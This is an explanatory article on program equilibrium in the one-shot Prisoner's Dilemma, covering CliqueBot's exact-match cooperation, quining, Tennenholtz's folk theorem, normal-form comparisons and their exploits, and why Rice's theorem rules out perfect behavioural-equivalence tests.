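# Program equilibrium and superficial changes to source code: why exact-match bots stop cooperating, and what has been proposed instead

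## The game in which programs read each other's source code

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the source code of the other player's program and then chooses an action. Preston McAfee described such a game in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, and the field is now called open-source game theory. Much of its literature concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two self-interested players both defect even though both would do better if they cooperated. Programs that read each other's code can achieve mutual cooperation. The oldest program that does so cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so a stray space in one copy makes both programs defect. Some later programs instead search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and others run the opponent's code to find out.

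### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the game to an early 1950 experiment in which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prison sentences to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists.

Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that uses money instead of prison sentences in a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Two strangers each choose between taking $1 for themselves and giving the other $3. Each gets $3 if both give and $1 if both take. If only one gives, the taker gets $4 and the giver gets nothing. Subtracting 1 from each amount keeps them in the same order and produces the payoffs below, where C (cooperate) stands for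 giving, D (defect) stands for taking, and Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays C** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Player 2 plays C, Player 1 gets 2 from C and 3 from D. If Player 2 plays D, Player 1 gets −1 from C and 0 from D. In both cases, playing D instead of C raises Player 1's payoff by 1 and lowers Player 2's by 3. Player 2 has the same incentives, so if each player does what is best for themselves, both play D and get 0, although both would get 2 if they played C. The pair (D,D) is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of actions from which neither player gains by switching alone.

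The game is one-shot, so players can't punish a defection in a later round. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, adds the condition that the payoffs already include everything at stake, such as a player's reputation. His numbers differ slightly from those above. Mutual defectors get 1 each and a lone cooperator gets 0, so playing D raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, require only that a player gets the most from defecting alone, less from mutual cooperation, less still from mutual defection, and the least from cooperating alone. Only this order matters for programs without randomness. If programs act at random, the sizes of the payoffs matter too, because the players then compare averages.

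### Programs in place of actions

Let p₁ and p₂ be the programs that the two players submit. Player 1's program takes the text of p₂ as input and returns an action, p₁(p₂). Player 2's program takes the text of p₁ and returns p₂(p₁). Each program receives the other's code but not its action. The payoffs are those in the table for this pair of actions. Oesterheld (2022) sets up the game this way in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*.

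The two simplest programs ignore their input. In the programming language Python they look like this:

```
def CooperateBot(opponent):
    return "C"

def DefectBot(opponent):
    return "D"
```

A match between them gives −1 to the player who submitted CooperateBot and 3 to the other. A program may also use the text it receives. One of Oesterheld's examples in the AXRP interview plays C if the fifth character of the opponent's code is an "a". The rules allow this program, though nobody has a reason to submit it.

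Tennenholtz (2004) named the solution concept for these games in *Program Equilibrium*. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player can gain by submitting a different program while the other's stays fixed. The pair (DefectBot, DefectBot) is a program equilibrium because no program can get more than 0 against DefectBot. If both players submit CooperateBot, either could get 3 instead of 2 by switching to DefectBot, so that pair is not an equilibrium. A player in equilibrium may have many equally good programs to choose from, since switching to a program with the same payoff does not count as a gain.

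The argument for D compares a player's two actions while holding the other player's action fixed. In a program game, the other player's program is fixed, but its action can depend on the source code it reads. A player who replaces a cooperative program with DefectBot may therefore change the opponent's action from C to D and get 0 instead of 2.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call a program unexploitable if it never plays C against an opponent that plays D against it, so its owner never gets the −1 payoff in the table. CooperateBot is exploitable, while DefectBot is unexploitable but earns nothing against a copy of itself.

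If two programs without randomness cooperate with each other, they form a program equilibrium exactly when both are unexploitable. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, and a player can get more only by playing D against the opponent's C, which gives 3. If both programs are unexploitable, neither player can achieve this by switching programs. If one is exploitable, the other player can gain by switching to a program that exploits it.

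### Programs that never halt

The game assumes that both programs return an action. But a program with a loop may run forever, and two programs that each begin by running the other will never stop. The organiser cannot reliably screen out such programs, because Alan Turing proved in 1937 that no general procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop.

Tennenholtz ensures that every program halts by using a small programming language that has assignments, comparisons and if-then-else statements but no loops. That language is too limited for most of the later designs, which search through proofs or run the opponent's code. Duclaux and colleagues allow only sets of programs in which every program halts against every other. Oesterheld allows either a similar guarantee or a rule that counts a program that never halts as playing D. Fortnow's *Program Equilibria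 and Discounted Computation Time* (2008) allows any program but reduces the payoffs as computation time increases.

Tournaments limit how long programs can run. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, entered one in which contestants wrote very short JavaScript programs and the organisers threw out any program that ran for too long. Under such a limit, two programs that would return the same action can have different outcomes if only the faster one finishes in time.

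### How a program refers to its own text

A program needs its own source code if it compares that code with the opponent's or tries to work out how the opponent would act against it. The computer that runs the game can supply the code, as Oesterheld assumes. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) instead attach a copy of each program's code to the program. A program can also obtain its own code without such help, by a technique called quining.

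Pasting the program's text into the program does not work. The paste makes the text longer, so the pasted copy is already out of date, and pasting the longer text only repeats the trouble. Quining gets round this by storing an incomplete description and using it twice. An instruction in English shows the idea:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

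Anyone who obeys will write out the entire instruction, including the part in quotation marks. The Python version is two lines long:

```
t = 't = %r\nprint(t %% t)'
print(t % t)
```

The first line stores a template under the name `t`. The template contains the text of both lines of the program, with a gap, `%r`, where the template itself belongs. (`\n` stands for a line break and `%%` for a single percent sign.) The second line fills the gap with the template, adds the quotation marks and prints the result, which is an exact copy of the two-line program. A program in a program game would keep this text instead of printing it, and could then check whether the opponent's code matches it.

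Programs can be written to reproduce their own source code in every general-purpose programming language, by a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene. Formulas of arithmetic can refer to themselves in a similar way, by the diagonal lemma, and Barasz and colleagues call both techniques "quining". Oesterheld's results hold whether programs receive their own text or reproduce it.

### The text and what it computes

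Tennenholtz builds on John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file, a string of characters that other programs can read and compare with other files. The instructions compute a function that assigns an action to each possible opponent's code. Many different files describe the same function. For example, a program that counts to ten and then returns C has different text from CooperateBot but plays the same action against every opponent.

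In the literature, a "syntactic" test is one that depends only on a program's text. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, apply the word to the program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. A superficial change alters a program's text, such as its spacing or variable names, but not the computation it describes. Cooperation between two programs is brittle if a superficial change to either one destroys it.

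Self-reference blurs the distinction. In the AXRP interview, Filan compared two programs. One plays C if the opponent's code is equal to its own, and D otherwise. The other plays D if the opponent's code is different from its own, and C otherwise. Each program cooperates with its own copies and defects against copies of the other, because "its own" refers to a different text in each. They therefore behave differently, even though they look like two wordings of one rule. Adding a space to any program that checks for exact copies has the same effect. The change is superficial in the sense that the instructions stay the same, step for step, but they now refer to a different text.

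### Six kinds of change

Most work since the early papers has looked for cooperation that does not depend on where a programmer puts spaces and semicolons. Yet Oesterheld concedes to AXRP that this robustness remains an intuitive notion, without a formal definition of the kind that Nash equilibrium has. A scale of changes, from slight to drastic, can do some of the same work. The following program will serve as an example:

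```
def act(opponent):
    limit = 100
    answer = "C"
    if len(opponent) > limit:
        answer = "D"
    return answer
```

A program could play C against any program of at most 100 characters and D against anything longer. This is a bad strategy because it cooperates with DefectBot, which is short and always plays D.

| Step | What changes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spacing and line breaks | A blank line after `limit = 100` |
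| 2 | Comments, which are notes that the computer skips | `# too long to trust` at the end of the `if` line |
| 3 | Variable names | `n` instead of `limit`, in both places |
| 4 | Order of independent statements | `answer = "C"` above `limit = 100` |
| 5 | Another algorithm with the same results | A loop that counts the characters one by one, instead of `len` |
| 6 | Another programming language | The same rule in JavaScript |

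Several of these steps come from the literature. Oesterheld's example of a harmless difference, given in the AXRP interview, is an extra space, and Critch's is a comment. Critch also points out that two programs that insist on equality will defect against each other if one is in C++ and the other in Python. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, used steps 2 and 3 to test whether language models could predict the behaviour of Python programs from their logic alone. They removed the comments and replaced the names with meaningless strings.

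Changes lower in the table take more knowledge to recognise as harmless. A mechanical rule can delete comments, but before swapping two statements, a programmer has to check that neither depends on the other. With a new algorithm or language, the programmer has to check that the results are the same for every input, which is easy to get wrong. JavaScript's usual measure of length counts a simple emoji as two characters, while Python's counts it as one, so a careless translation of the example would act differently against a few opponents.

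Step 1 covers only the spacing that the language ignores, because other spacing can change what a program does. Python, for example, uses indentation to mark which lines belong together. Four more spaces in front of `return answer` would move that line into the block under `if`. The program would then return D against long opponents and nothing against short ones, so it would never play C. Spaces inside quotation marks also matter, both in Python and in other languages.

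A program that accepts more variations on a text may also accept some that defect. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld recalls an early tournament, from about 2014, in which many entries checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word. He remembers that the winning program contained such words and defected anyway. An exact comparison can't be deceived this way, but it fails at step 1. Which programs keep cooperating when one of them changes along this scale, and how much risk of exploitation do their owners accept?

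## CliqueBot: cooperating only with an exact copy

CliqueBot plays C if the opponent's source code is identical to its own, and D otherwise. In Python it looks like this:

```
def CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent == my_source:
        return "C"
    else:
        return "D"
```

Here `my_source` is the program's own text, which the program either receives from the computer running the game or produces by quining. Barasz and colleagues named the program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with the "clique" of programs identical to itself. Other authors call it MIRROR, IsMeBot or the self-recognising player.

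Suppose both players submit CliqueBot. Each program finds that the two texts match, so both play C and each player gets 2. If Player 1 submits any other program, its text differs from CliqueBot's by at least one character, so Player 2's CliqueBot plays D. Player 1 then gets 0 by playing D or −1 by playing C, both less than 2. The same holds for Player 2, so two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium.

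The proof uses only the fact that the replacement program's text differs from CliqueBot's. A player who changes CliqueBot by a single space therefore loses the payoff of 2, just as a player who switches to DefectBot does.

CliqueBot is also unexploitable. It plays C only against a program with the same text as its own, and that program runs the same comparison and plays C too.

### Five versions of one idea

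Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, arrived at the program from an argument for cooperation that Anatol Rapoport put forward in 1966. If both players are fully rational and in the same position, they will reach the same decision. Either both will choose C or both will choose D, so C is the better choice. The argument raises awkward questions about free will and about whether a choice can affect the past. Howard set these aside by replacing the people with programs. He took up the game theorist Ken Binmore's suggestion to study players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. A Gödel number encodes the whole text of a program or formula as a single number.

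Howard imagined a tournament in which every program plays every other program once, with five copies of DefectBot and five of MIRROR, his name for CliqueBot. Each MIRROR cooperates with the four other MIRRORs, and all other games end in mutual defection. Howard gave each player 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, so each MIRROR scores 13 and each DefectBot scores 9. If mutual defection is worth 0 instead, the scores are 8 and 0.

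He also had to show that a program can recognise itself, and his appendix contains one that does, in a dialect of the programming language BASIC. It has 37 numbered lines. The first 18 hold the instructions, the next 18 hold the same instructions again as stored data, and the last marks the end. Two of the lines show the pattern:

```
70 linenum = linenum + 10
250 DATA linenum = linenum + 10
```

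The program uses quining to compare source code instead of printing it, and goes through its stored data twice. On the first pass, it puts a line number in front of each item and checks the result against the opponent's instructions. On the second pass, it also inserts the word `DATA` and checks the result against the opponent's stored copy. If every line matches, it prints "Same Program". At the first difference, it prints "Different Program" and stops.

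As his article was going to press, Howard discovered that Preston McAfee had independently established the same result in an unpublished 1984 article, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. According to LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, McAfee's version was a formula in recursion theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can compute. Nakayama reports in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* that Ariel Rubinstein described self-recognising programs in words in a 1998 book, *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, and discussed several uses for them in economics.

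Tennenholtz came to the idea from computer science. His example is a pair of programmers who each decide whether to open private resources, such as disk space, to public use. In his small programming language, CliqueBot takes three lines:

```
IF P1 = P2 THEN DO (1,0);
ELSE DO (0,1);
STOP;
```

`P1` and `P2` are the two submitted files, and the numbers after `DO` are the probabilities of C and D. The program compares the files directly, so it needs no stored copy of itself. Tennenholtz saw this as giving a precise meaning to the offer "I will cooperate if you will cooperate", a conditional move that earlier writers had discussed.

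Lance Fortnow later extended the approach to programs with loops, and Critch considers the programs in that work as fragile as the simple equality test.

### The folk theorem

Comparing program texts can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz's main theorem describes all of them for any game with finitely many actions. Stating the theorem requires two definitions.

A pair of payoffs is feasible if the players can reach it, on average, with some pair of strategies, where a strategy may choose between actions at random. A player's threat value is the lowest payoff to which the opponent can hold that player, given that the player responds as well as possible. For Player 1 it is

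v₁ = min over s₂ of max over s₁ of u₁(s₁, s₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the two strategies and u₁ is Player 1's average payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the harshest thing Player 2 can do is to play D. Player 1's best response is D as well, so the threat value is 0.

The theorem states that a pair of payoffs occurs in some program equilibrium exactly when it is feasible and gives each player at least their threat value. Game theorists call results of this form "folk theorems", after a similar result for repeated games that was widely known in the field before anyone published it. In a repeated game, players deter deviations by threatening to punish them in later rounds. A program game has only one round, but a deviation is visible in the source code, so the other player's program can punish it in that round.

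For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the theorem is easy to work out. If Player 1 plays C with probability p and Player 2 plays C with probability q, their average payoffs are 3q − p and 3p − q. Any p and q that make both numbers at least 0 will do. For example, if Player 1 cooperates half the time and Player 2 always cooperates, Player 1 gets 2.5 and Player 2 gets 0.5. This lopsided arrangement is an equilibrium outcome too, and both players can support it by submitting the following program:

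```
if the opponent's text differs from mine:
    play D
else if I am Player 1:
    play C with probability 1/2, otherwise D
else:
    play C
```

Tennenholtz lets each program look up which player it belongs to, so both players can submit the same text and still act differently. Player 2 might prefer to play D against a generous opponent, but a program that does so must have a different text. Player 1's program will then play D, and Player 2 will get at most 0 instead of 0.5. CliqueBot is the version of this program that assigns C to both players.

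The proof for other games follows the same pattern. The program stores the target strategies and, for each player, the strategy that limits that player to the threat value. A player who submits a different text gets at most the threat value, and the target strategies already give each player at least that much, so nobody gains by switching. With three or more players, each program checks every other player's text, and if exactly one differs, everyone else punishes the player who submitted it.

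No equilibrium can give a player less than the threat value. By a theorem of von Neumann, each player in a two-player game has a strategy that guarantees at least this value whatever the opponent does. A player who was getting less could therefore do better by submitting a program that always follows that strategy (DefectBot, in the Prisoner's Dilemma).

Fortnow proves a related theorem for his model, covering payoffs that players can reach only by coordinating their random choices, such as by watching the same coin toss. His lower limit for each player is the lowest payoff that opponents can hold that player to without randomising.

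The programs in Tennenholtz's proof detect deviations only by comparing texts, so they treat a player who lays out the program differently the same as one who cheats. The players must also agree on more than spacing. If Player 1 submits the program above and Player 2 submits one with the two parts reversed, each program finds a different text and plays D. Both players get 0, although either would have been better off accepting the other's proposal.

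### One extra space

Suppose two players agree to submit CliqueBot, but Player 2 adds a space at the end of a line. Player 1's program finds a text that differs from its own and plays D. Player 2's move depends on whether the program looks for its new text or its old one.

If the computer supplies `my_source`, the supplied text includes the new space. Player 2's program compares this text with Player 1's, which lacks the space, and plays D. Each player gets 0 instead of 2. The same thing happens in Tennenholtz's language, where the program compares the two submitted files and has no stored copy that could be out of date.

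If Player 2's program contains a stored copy of its text, the programmer may change the instructions and forget to update the copy. The program then still compares against the old text, finds a match in Player 1's submission, and plays C, while Player 1's program plays D. Player 2 gets −1 and Player 1 gets 3.

Howard's BASIC program can go wrong in this way. A programmer who inserts spaces into line 70 has to insert the same spaces into line 250 for the program to recognise its own new text. If the programmer changes only line 70, the program prints "Same Program" for the original and "Different Program" for a copy of itself. Howard mentions both changes when he explains how to make a new variant.

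| Player 2 submits | Player 1's CliqueBot plays | Player 2's program plays | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | C | C | 2 | 2 |
| An edited bot that looks for its new text | D | D | 0 | 0 |
| An edited bot that still looks for the old text | D | C | 3 | −1 |

CliqueBot cannot be exploited, even after an edit, as long as it looks for its own current text. The usual harm of an edit is therefore lost cooperation. An edited bot can be exploited only if it still looks for the old text, in which case Player 1 gains 1 from the other programmer's mistake.

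A bot that still checks for its old text after being edited is no longer a CliqueBot, since it defects against copies of itself. It cooperates only with the original, which defects against it. Nakayama calls a program self-sacrificing if it defects against itself but cooperates with some other program, and shows that every self-recognising program has a self-sacrificing counterpart.

An edit can also stop a program from running. Tennenholtz assigns such a program a payoff worse than any in the game, so that no player has a reason to submit one.

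### The cost of having many variants

Suppose that n variants of CliqueBot are in circulation, and that each looks for its own current text. Each player picks one at random, with equal probability and without knowing what the other has picked. Whichever variant Player 1 picks, Player 2 picks the same one with probability 1/n. A match pays 2 and a mismatch pays 0, so each player's expected payoff is

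(1/n) × 2 + (1 − 1/n) × 0 = 2/n.

With two variants, each player's expected payoff is 1, and with ten it is 0.2. A program can easily have far more than ten variants. If there are ten places in the code where a programmer may or may not add an extra space, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible texts. Two programmers who make each choice at random can expect about 0.002 each, which is close to what two DefectBots get.

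In practice some texts will be more common than others. A player whose text is used by a share s of a large population has an expected payoff of 2s. If 60% of players use one text and 40% use another, the larger group expects 1.2 and the smaller group 0.8, so a player who can see which text is more common should copy it.

A new variant does badly even if it is an improvement. Howard points out that when everyone uses the same self-recognising program, a small group of invaders cannot exploit them and would die out if payoffs determined how many offspring a program had. This protects the population against DefectBot, but the population also defects against harmless newcomers. A programmer who corrects a spelling mistake in a comment will get 0 against everyone who still uses the old version.

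### Objections to the exact match

Howard raised the main objection in the same article that presented the program. Extra spaces in the source code create many types of program, each cooperating only with its own type, "although the differences between types are minute". He noted that this also happens in the real world. He thought it was a real problem to cooperate with a wider range of opponents without being exploited by those that don't cooperate in return.

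He borrows a comparison from biology to show why the two aims conflict. Biologists have considered a hypothetical gene that gives its carriers a visible mark, such as a green beard, and also makes them help others who have the mark. A mutant with the beard but without the helpfulness could receive help without giving any. CliqueBot avoids this problem because its mark is the entire program, so any program with the mark also has the behaviour. A test that checks less than the whole text may let an impostor through.

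Howard also considered the objection that two identical programs are one individual, and so aren't playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. He answered that a program could compare only the part of the code that plays this game, so two programs could differ in everything else and still cooperate. He added that two different programs could each be written to recognise the other but not itself. Their cooperation would resemble symbiosis between species, and it couldn't be explained by the players being the same. Both designs still compare text, so a misplaced space could still prevent cooperation.

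Later authors mostly repeat the point about variants, but give examples of differences that are harder to avoid than a stray space. Nakayama regards self-recognising programs' inability to cooperate with very slightly different ones as a kind of inefficiency. Barasz and colleagues describe a population of CliqueBots as "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". They note that two CliqueBots would defect against each other if their programmers used different Gödel numberings. A Gödel numbering encodes a text as a number, and the same program has a different number under each encoding. A programmer could therefore copy the rule perfectly and still produce a program that fails the test because it uses a different encoding.

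Critch's example of one program in C++ and another in Python shows a similar difficulty on a larger scale, since the two texts have almost nothing in common even if the programmers intended the same design. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* calls the equilibria in Tennenholtz's folk theorem "extremely fragile" and gives the example of someone from a different community who writes a slightly different CliqueBot. Programmers in one community may share a language, a style guide and perhaps a published version of the program, but an outsider who has only heard the idea described will almost certainly write a different text.

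These critics don't dispute that CliqueBot works when the texts match, but they object that the theory doesn't explain how the players come to submit the same text. Every variant of CliqueBot forms an equilibrium with its own copies, so each player has to guess which variant the other will submit. A programmer can extend CliqueBot with a list of other texts to accept, but someone still has to choose which texts to include.

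### Agreeing on a text in advance

The objections are much weaker if the players can communicate before they submit their programs. They could choose a text together or use one that a third party has published. They don't need a contract or a court to enforce the agreement, because a player who submits any other text gets at most 0. Tennenholtz already assumes that the players have agreed on a programming language, and agreeing on a few lines of text requires little more.

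After that, checking equality takes little compute. The program reads each character at most once and stops at the first difference, so it always halts and is unlikely to exceed a time limit. It doesn't have to run or understand the opponent's code, which is an advantage if the opponent is a large neural network. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out, in discussing programs that search for proofs, that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about such a network.

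The check is also safe. An opponent can't pass it by including the right keywords or imitating the agreed program's style, and a player who miscopies the text will usually lose only the gains from cooperation. The exception is a program that contains an outdated copy of itself, and the players can rule that out by letting the computer supply the text.

The players have to agree on the file character for character. Windows programs traditionally mark the end of a line with two characters, and Linux programs with one. A text editor that converts line endings on saving would produce a different file that looks the same on screen. The players could guard against this by exchanging the finished files and comparing them before the game.

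Players who have never been in contact can't take such precautions. LaVictoire and colleagues observe that CliqueBot requires coordination beyond the exchange of source code, citing its history as an example. McAfee and Howard came up with the program independently, but one wrote it as a formula of recursion theory and the other wrote it in BASIC. Even with an interpreter that could run both, their programs would have defected against each other.

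## Allowing for layout: lists, normal forms and tests of equivalence

McAfee's and Howard's programs could have cooperated if each had accepted the other's text as well as its own. One way to repair CliqueBot is to give it a list of texts to accept. Another is to keep a single text but have the program ignore differences in layout. A more ambitious option is to have the program check whether its opponent behaves as it does.

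### Lists and schemas

A program with a list plays C if the opponent's text is on the list, and D otherwise. Its programmer can't safely add other people's CliqueBots to the list. Suppose Player 1 extends a CliqueBot so that it also accepts Player 2's. Player 2's CliqueBot still accepts only its own text, so it plays D while Player 1's program plays C, and Player 1 gets −1. Barasz and colleagues therefore advise listing only programs that would cooperate with the extended version.

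Each program's list has to include the other program's text, which brings back the problem of pasting a text into itself. If each program contained the other's full text, each would be longer than the other. Quining avoids this too, because both programs can store templates for the two texts and build the full texts when they run. But changing either program then means updating both. If ten programmers share such a list and admit an eleventh, all ten have to replace their programs, and the new versions won't match the list in any old version still in use.

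A schema is a pattern with gaps, so it can match many texts. For example, a bot could accept any text made up of one comment line followed by the bot's own code. Programmers could then put their names and the date at the top without losing cooperation. The gap, which here is the comment's text, must not allow a line break, since anything after the break would run as code.

Barasz and colleagues grant that lists and schemas help somewhat, but they call the resulting cooperation brittle and opaque because "it takes a predefined circle of mutual cooperators as given". The programmer does all the reasoning about whom to trust before the game starts.

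### Comparing normal forms

A normal form is a standardised version of a text. If N is a procedure that produces it, a bot can compare the standardised versions instead of the originals:

```
def NormalFormBot(opponent):
    if N(opponent) == N(my_source):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

CliqueBot is the special case in which N returns every text unchanged. If N removes optional spaces, variants that differ only in those spaces cooperate with each other, so two players who pick among them at random get 2 each.

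Adding a space to NormalFormBot doesn't change N(my_source), so the bot accepts exactly the same opponents as before, even if its stored copy of the text lacks the new space.

Nakayama's *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* generalizes this kind of bot. It starts from an ancestor program and a set of descendants that compute the same function, such as versions with redundant instructions added. Two programs are kin if they have a common ancestor. If an algorithm can always determine whether two programs are kin, there is a bot that cooperates with its kin and defects against everyone else, and all its kin do the same. Outsiders cannot displace such a family in an evolving population, just as they cannot displace CliqueBots.

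How many changes leave cooperation intact depends on N. The differences can be seen with the program from the scale of six changes, which plays D against opponents longer than 100 characters.

The simplest useful N deletes comments and the spacing that the language ignores. It takes care of steps 1 and 2.

Comparing syntax trees covers the same two steps more reliably. Before running a program, Python turns its text into a tree of its grammatical structure. The `if` statement, for example, has one branch for its condition and another for the lines it controls. The tree omits comments, line lengths, redundant brackets and the choice between `"C"` and `'C'`. It keeps variable names, so a program with `n` instead of `limit` has a different tree.

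To handle step 3, N can rename the variables in order of appearance. In the example, `opponent` becomes `v1`, `limit` becomes `v2` and `answer` becomes `v3`, and the version with `n` gives the same result. N must not rename built-in functions such as `len`. Otherwise Python's `min` and `max` would become the same symbol, and N would treat a program that takes the smallest of several numbers as equivalent to one that takes the largest.

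Step 4 changes the numbering, because moving `answer = "C"` above `limit = 100` swaps the two variables' numbers. N can prevent this by putting neighbouring statements in a fixed order before numbering the variables, for instance by sorting them by the values they assign. It must first check that neither statement depends on the other.

| What the bot compares | Steps it survives |
|---|---|
| The exact text | None |
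| The text without comments and ignorable spacing | 1 and 2 |
| The syntax tree | 1 and 2 |
| The syntax tree with numbered variables | 1 to 3 |
| The same, after sorting independent statements | 1 to 4, where the check for independence succeeds |

None of these reaches step 5. A programmer could add a rule that replaces one particular counting loop with `len`, but there are endlessly many ways to write the loop. Step 6 is even harder to reach, because a normal form for Python can't match Critch's pair of programs, one in C++ and the other in Python.

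The code for N is part of the bot, so the players still have to agree on N and on the code that computes it, though they no longer have to agree on how to lay that code out. If one player compares syntax trees and the other compares trees with numbered variables, their programs contain different instructions and fail both tests. Each then plays D, even though the players disagree only about how lenient to be.

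### When a normal form is safe

A more lenient N accepts more programs, and its owner has to be sure that all of them cooperate. For a bot p, the condition is:

for every program q, if N(q) = N(p), then q(p) = C.

The condition requires every program with the same normal form as the bot to play C against it. The bot plays C against exactly these programs, so it is unexploitable if and only if the condition holds. When it does, two copies of the bot form a program equilibrium for the same reason that two CliqueBots do, and so do any two variants that share its normal form.

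Syntax trees meet the condition because a program with the same tree as NormalFormBot runs the same instructions. These use `my_source` only to compute N(my_source), which is the same for both programs, so the program finds a match whenever NormalFormBot does.

Deleting every space does not meet the condition in Python. Suppose a bot contains the following lines, where `same(opp)` checks whether the opponent's text matches the bot's own once all spaces are gone, and `log()` makes a note of the mismatch:

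```
a = "C"
if not same(opp):
    log()
    a = "D"
return a
```

The bot sets its answer to C and changes it to D if the texts don't match. An opponent can submit the same program with four spaces fewer:

```
a = "C"
if not same(opp):
    log()
a = "D"
return a
```

The line `a = "D"` no longer belongs to the `if`, so this program sets its answer to D in every case, but its text without spaces is the same as before. The original therefore finds a match and plays C, which gives its owner −1 and the opponent 3. The trick depends on the call to `log()`, because Python would not run the program if nothing were left under the `if`. This particular edit would be harmless in JavaScript, where curly brackets mark which lines belong together.

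Deleting comments can go wrong as well. A programmer might write a procedure that keeps only the part of each line before the first `#`, the sign that starts a comment in Python:

```
def strip(text):
    kept = ""
    for line in text.splitlines():
        kept += line.split("#")[0]
    return kept
```

The `#` in the fourth line is inside quotation marks and doesn't start a comment, but `strip` discards the rest of that line anyway. An opponent can therefore copy the bot and add `; return text` at the end of the line. In the copy, `strip` returns every text unchanged, so the copy compares the full texts, finds a difference and plays D. The original discards the addition before comparing, so it plays C.

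Both bots do worse than CliqueBot against these opponents, since CliqueBot would have detected the edit and got 0. Their programmers could have avoided the mistakes by using Python's own parser, which tracks indentation and can tell a comment from a `#` in quotation marks.

### Testing for the same behaviour

Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program Equilibrium—A Program Reasoning Approach*, consider a bot that compares what the two programs do instead of comparing their text. It plays C if the opponent would play the same action as the bot against every possible program, and D otherwise. Such a bot would still cooperate after any of the six changes, provided that the change left the program's behaviour the same.

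It would also be safe. The bot p behaves like itself, so p(p) = C. Any q that behaves like p against everyone also cooperates with p, because q(p) = p(p) = C.

Nobody can write this bot, because of a theorem by the logician H. G. Rice. According to course notes from Grinnell College (2022), the theorem applies to a property of programs under two conditions: some programs have the property and others lack it, and any two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. No algorithm can then decide, for every program, whether it has the property. "Plays C against everyone" meets both conditions, and so does "behaves like this bot".

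Rice's theorem covers all programs, including those that run forever. One might hope to escape it by admitting only programs that always halt, as many versions of the game do. The following argument shows that this doesn't help. Take any machine M, meaning a program that runs without input, and build a bot from it:

```
run M for as many steps as the opponent's text has characters
if M has halted by then:
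    play C
else:
    play D
```

The bot always halts, because every text has a finite length. If M never halts, the bot plays D against everyone, like DefectBot. If M halts after, say, 5,000 steps, the bot plays C against every opponent with at least 5,000 characters. Such opponents exist because anyone can lengthen a program with comments, so the bot does not behave like DefectBot.

The bot therefore behaves like DefectBot exactly when M never halts. An algorithm that could decide whether any given bot behaves like DefectBot could also decide whether any given machine halts, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do that.

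A small change to the argument rules out the bot that compares behaviour. If such a bot p existed and always halted, we could build a program that runs M for the same number of steps, then plays the opposite of p's action if M has halted and copies p's action otherwise. This program always halts too, and it behaves like p exactly when M never halts. To decide whether to cooperate with it, p would have to solve the halting problem.

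Any normal form that satisfies the safety condition must therefore leave out some programs that behave exactly as the bot does. Nakayama points out that these programs fare badly. Each one plays C against the bot and every program that shares the bot's normal form, because the bot would, but they play D against it because its normal form is different. It gets −1 each time, even though it behaves exactly like a program that can't be exploited.

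### What a partial test can certify

Rice's theorem concerns tests that give a correct answer for every program. A checker can also return "don't know", and a bot that uses it can then play D. The bot's owner is safe from exploitation as long as every "same" is correct. If the checker misses a match, the owner loses only the gains from cooperation.

If programs look only at a limited part of the opponent's text, the checker can compare them on every possible version of that part. Two versions of the bot that plays C when the fifth character is an "a" behave alike if they agree on every possible fifth character and on texts too short to have one. A program without loops has finitely many paths through its instructions, so the checker can often compare two such programs path by path.

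The checker can also apply rewriting rules that never change a program's behaviour, such as swapping independent statements. If a series of these steps turns one program into the other, the two behave alike. In other cases, the checker can look for a proof that the two programs play the same action against every opponent, which would make them behaviourally equivalent. Such a proof can cover a new algorithm or a translation into another language, provided the checker has precise rules for what programs in both languages do.

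A search for a proof may go on forever if there is none, so the checker needs a limit. Nakayama explains in his account of decidable relations that a search for a number with a certain property may never end unless it stops at a fixed bound. The opponent's programmer can also save the checker the search by attaching a proof as a comment, since checking a proof line by line is much easier than finding one.

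Testing programs on sample opponents can reveal a difference but can't rule one out. For example, the bot built from a machine that halts after a million steps plays exactly like DefectBot against every program of fewer than a million characters.

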